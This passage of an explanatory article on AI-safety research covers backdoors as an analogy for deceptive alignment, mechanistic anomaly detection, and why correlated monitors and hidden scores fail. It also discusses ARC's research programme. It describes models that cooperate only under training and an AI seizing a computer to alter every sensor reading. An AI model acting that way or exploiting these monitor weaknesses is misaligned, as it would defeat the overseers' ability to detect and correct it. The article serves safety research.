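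The theorem about circuits rules out a single fast defence that works for every circuit, but it leaves open whether a defence could work for the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but much more likely to produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. The more hopeful theorems are hard to apply to large networks. A network's VC dimension typically grows at least as fast as its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect fewer than one input in billions, even with unlimited computing time.

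Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when they are absent. A fully cooperative model corresponds to $f$, and the deceptive one to $f^*$. The defender's guarantee relies on a random trigger, but the occasion for a deceptive model's misbehaviour depends on the model's design and training data, so the guarantee does not apply.

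Defences based on learning seem unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process produced the deception. Defences that examine the model's mechanism might do better. If a monitor could identify the part of the network that represents whether the model is in training, it might detect unusual activity there. This would not help much with a model that is strategic on every input, including the trusted ones.

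In practice, the defender may also know more than the game allows. In the circuit construction, someone with the original key could easily work out the correct answer to the trigger. Developers have a complete record of how they trained a model, including the data, and might find similarly useful information there. Christiano and colleagues call for versions of the game that give the defender such information.

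### Hidden scores and several scores

One response to the selection problem is to keep the support score out of training, so that nothing rewards the model for raising it. Google's comparison run is somewhat encouraging, because mentions of cheating didn't decline when the penalty no longer applied to the model's reasoning.

However, developers can select for a hidden score without showing it to the model. Suppose an abnormal model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a secret test, and the developers discard every model that fails and train another. If every model they train is abnormal, the chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is 88 per cent. Training can also change things that it doesn't directly reward. The reviewer at Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs alone can affect its written reasoning, and that new models may inherit uninformative reasoning from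 earlier ones whose outputs they learn from.

A monitor could also choose its comparisons at random after the model has produced an output, so that neither the model nor an attacker could prepare for them. The Rabin–Miller test for primes chooses its bases at random too, and it is reliable because mathematicians have proved that every odd composite number fails for most bases. But nobody has proved that every output with an abnormal origin would fail a known share of comparisons inside a neural network.

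Using several scores as monitors helps if they fail independently. Four monitors that each miss 10 per cent of abnormal outputs would then together miss only one in 10,000. If they all missed the same outputs, they would still miss 10 per cent together. Johnston and colleagues found that two detectors succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks, so real detectors can come close to this worse case. More monitors also raise more false alarms. If each one independently flags 5 per cent of normal outputs, four will flag about 18.5 per cent. Lowering that rate would again mean more misses.

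Michael Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center in June 2026, explains why dividing a network into small parts doesn't provide independent checks. A single neuron (one of the simple units that make up a layer) can't be deceptive. Deception would arise from the way neurons interact, so a monitor that examined them one at a time might find nothing wrong. Winer wants to break a computation into pieces that are simple and also can't "conspire", which he takes to mean that they must be independent. Read's formula has many simple pieces, but they aren't independent, and checking more of them in the same way would reveal nothing.

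An attacker or a search may still find it hard to satisfy many different measures at once, because the abnormal process has to keep every score high while producing the unwanted behaviour. Each new kind of measurement may rule out some ways of doing both. In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano makes a similar case for using many redundant sensors to detect tampering. The sensors would not need to detect it every time, because investigators could examine the records of a suspicious case for anything odd that could have been avoided, and reject the plan if they had any doubt. They could also use other AI systems to look for weaknesses in the sensors.

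He nevertheless gives two reasons not to rely on this. All the sensor readings end up in a dataset on some computer, and a system that took control of that computer could alter all the readings together. He also thinks it is dangerous to depend on a balance of power in which the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could.

A weaker requirement is that nobody could tamper with the sensors by accident. Tampering would then need a planner that aims at it, and investigators might recognise that aim in the planner even if they couldn't recognise tampering in the predictor. Christiano thinks recognising the aim would be harder than meeting the requirement, because a planner might also find successful plans without distinguishing honest ones from tampering.

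### ARC's programme in 2026

Mechanistic anomaly detection is no longer the centre of ARC's work. Winer, speaking for himself and not for ARC, calls it an optional part of the programme that is "mostly on the back burner". He thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (earning a high reward by cheating). But nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and Winer says he can't begin to explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

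The researchers now focus on estimating how a network behaves without sampling its behaviour. Sampling relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones, an assumption that a deceptive model would exploit. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method can estimate its average behaviour from its parameters at least as well as sampling can. The principle concerns typical networks with random parameters. The researchers already have an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network. They eventually want to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, even if it has never caused one in a test.

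Trained networks are not random, so these methods need extra information about the structure that training creates. ARC plans to collect it by watching the training process. Winer's reason is that the finished network could be obfuscated, which in the worst case could make analyzing it hopeless. Information from training would help in the same way that the original key would help the defender in the game.

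In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes ARC's research programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. The second bet reflects his earlier worry about Fermat's test, which was much easier to find than a way to tell primes from Carmichael numbers.

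Christiano still believes that explanations could help developers judge outputs by their causes, but ARC has done little work on this recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.
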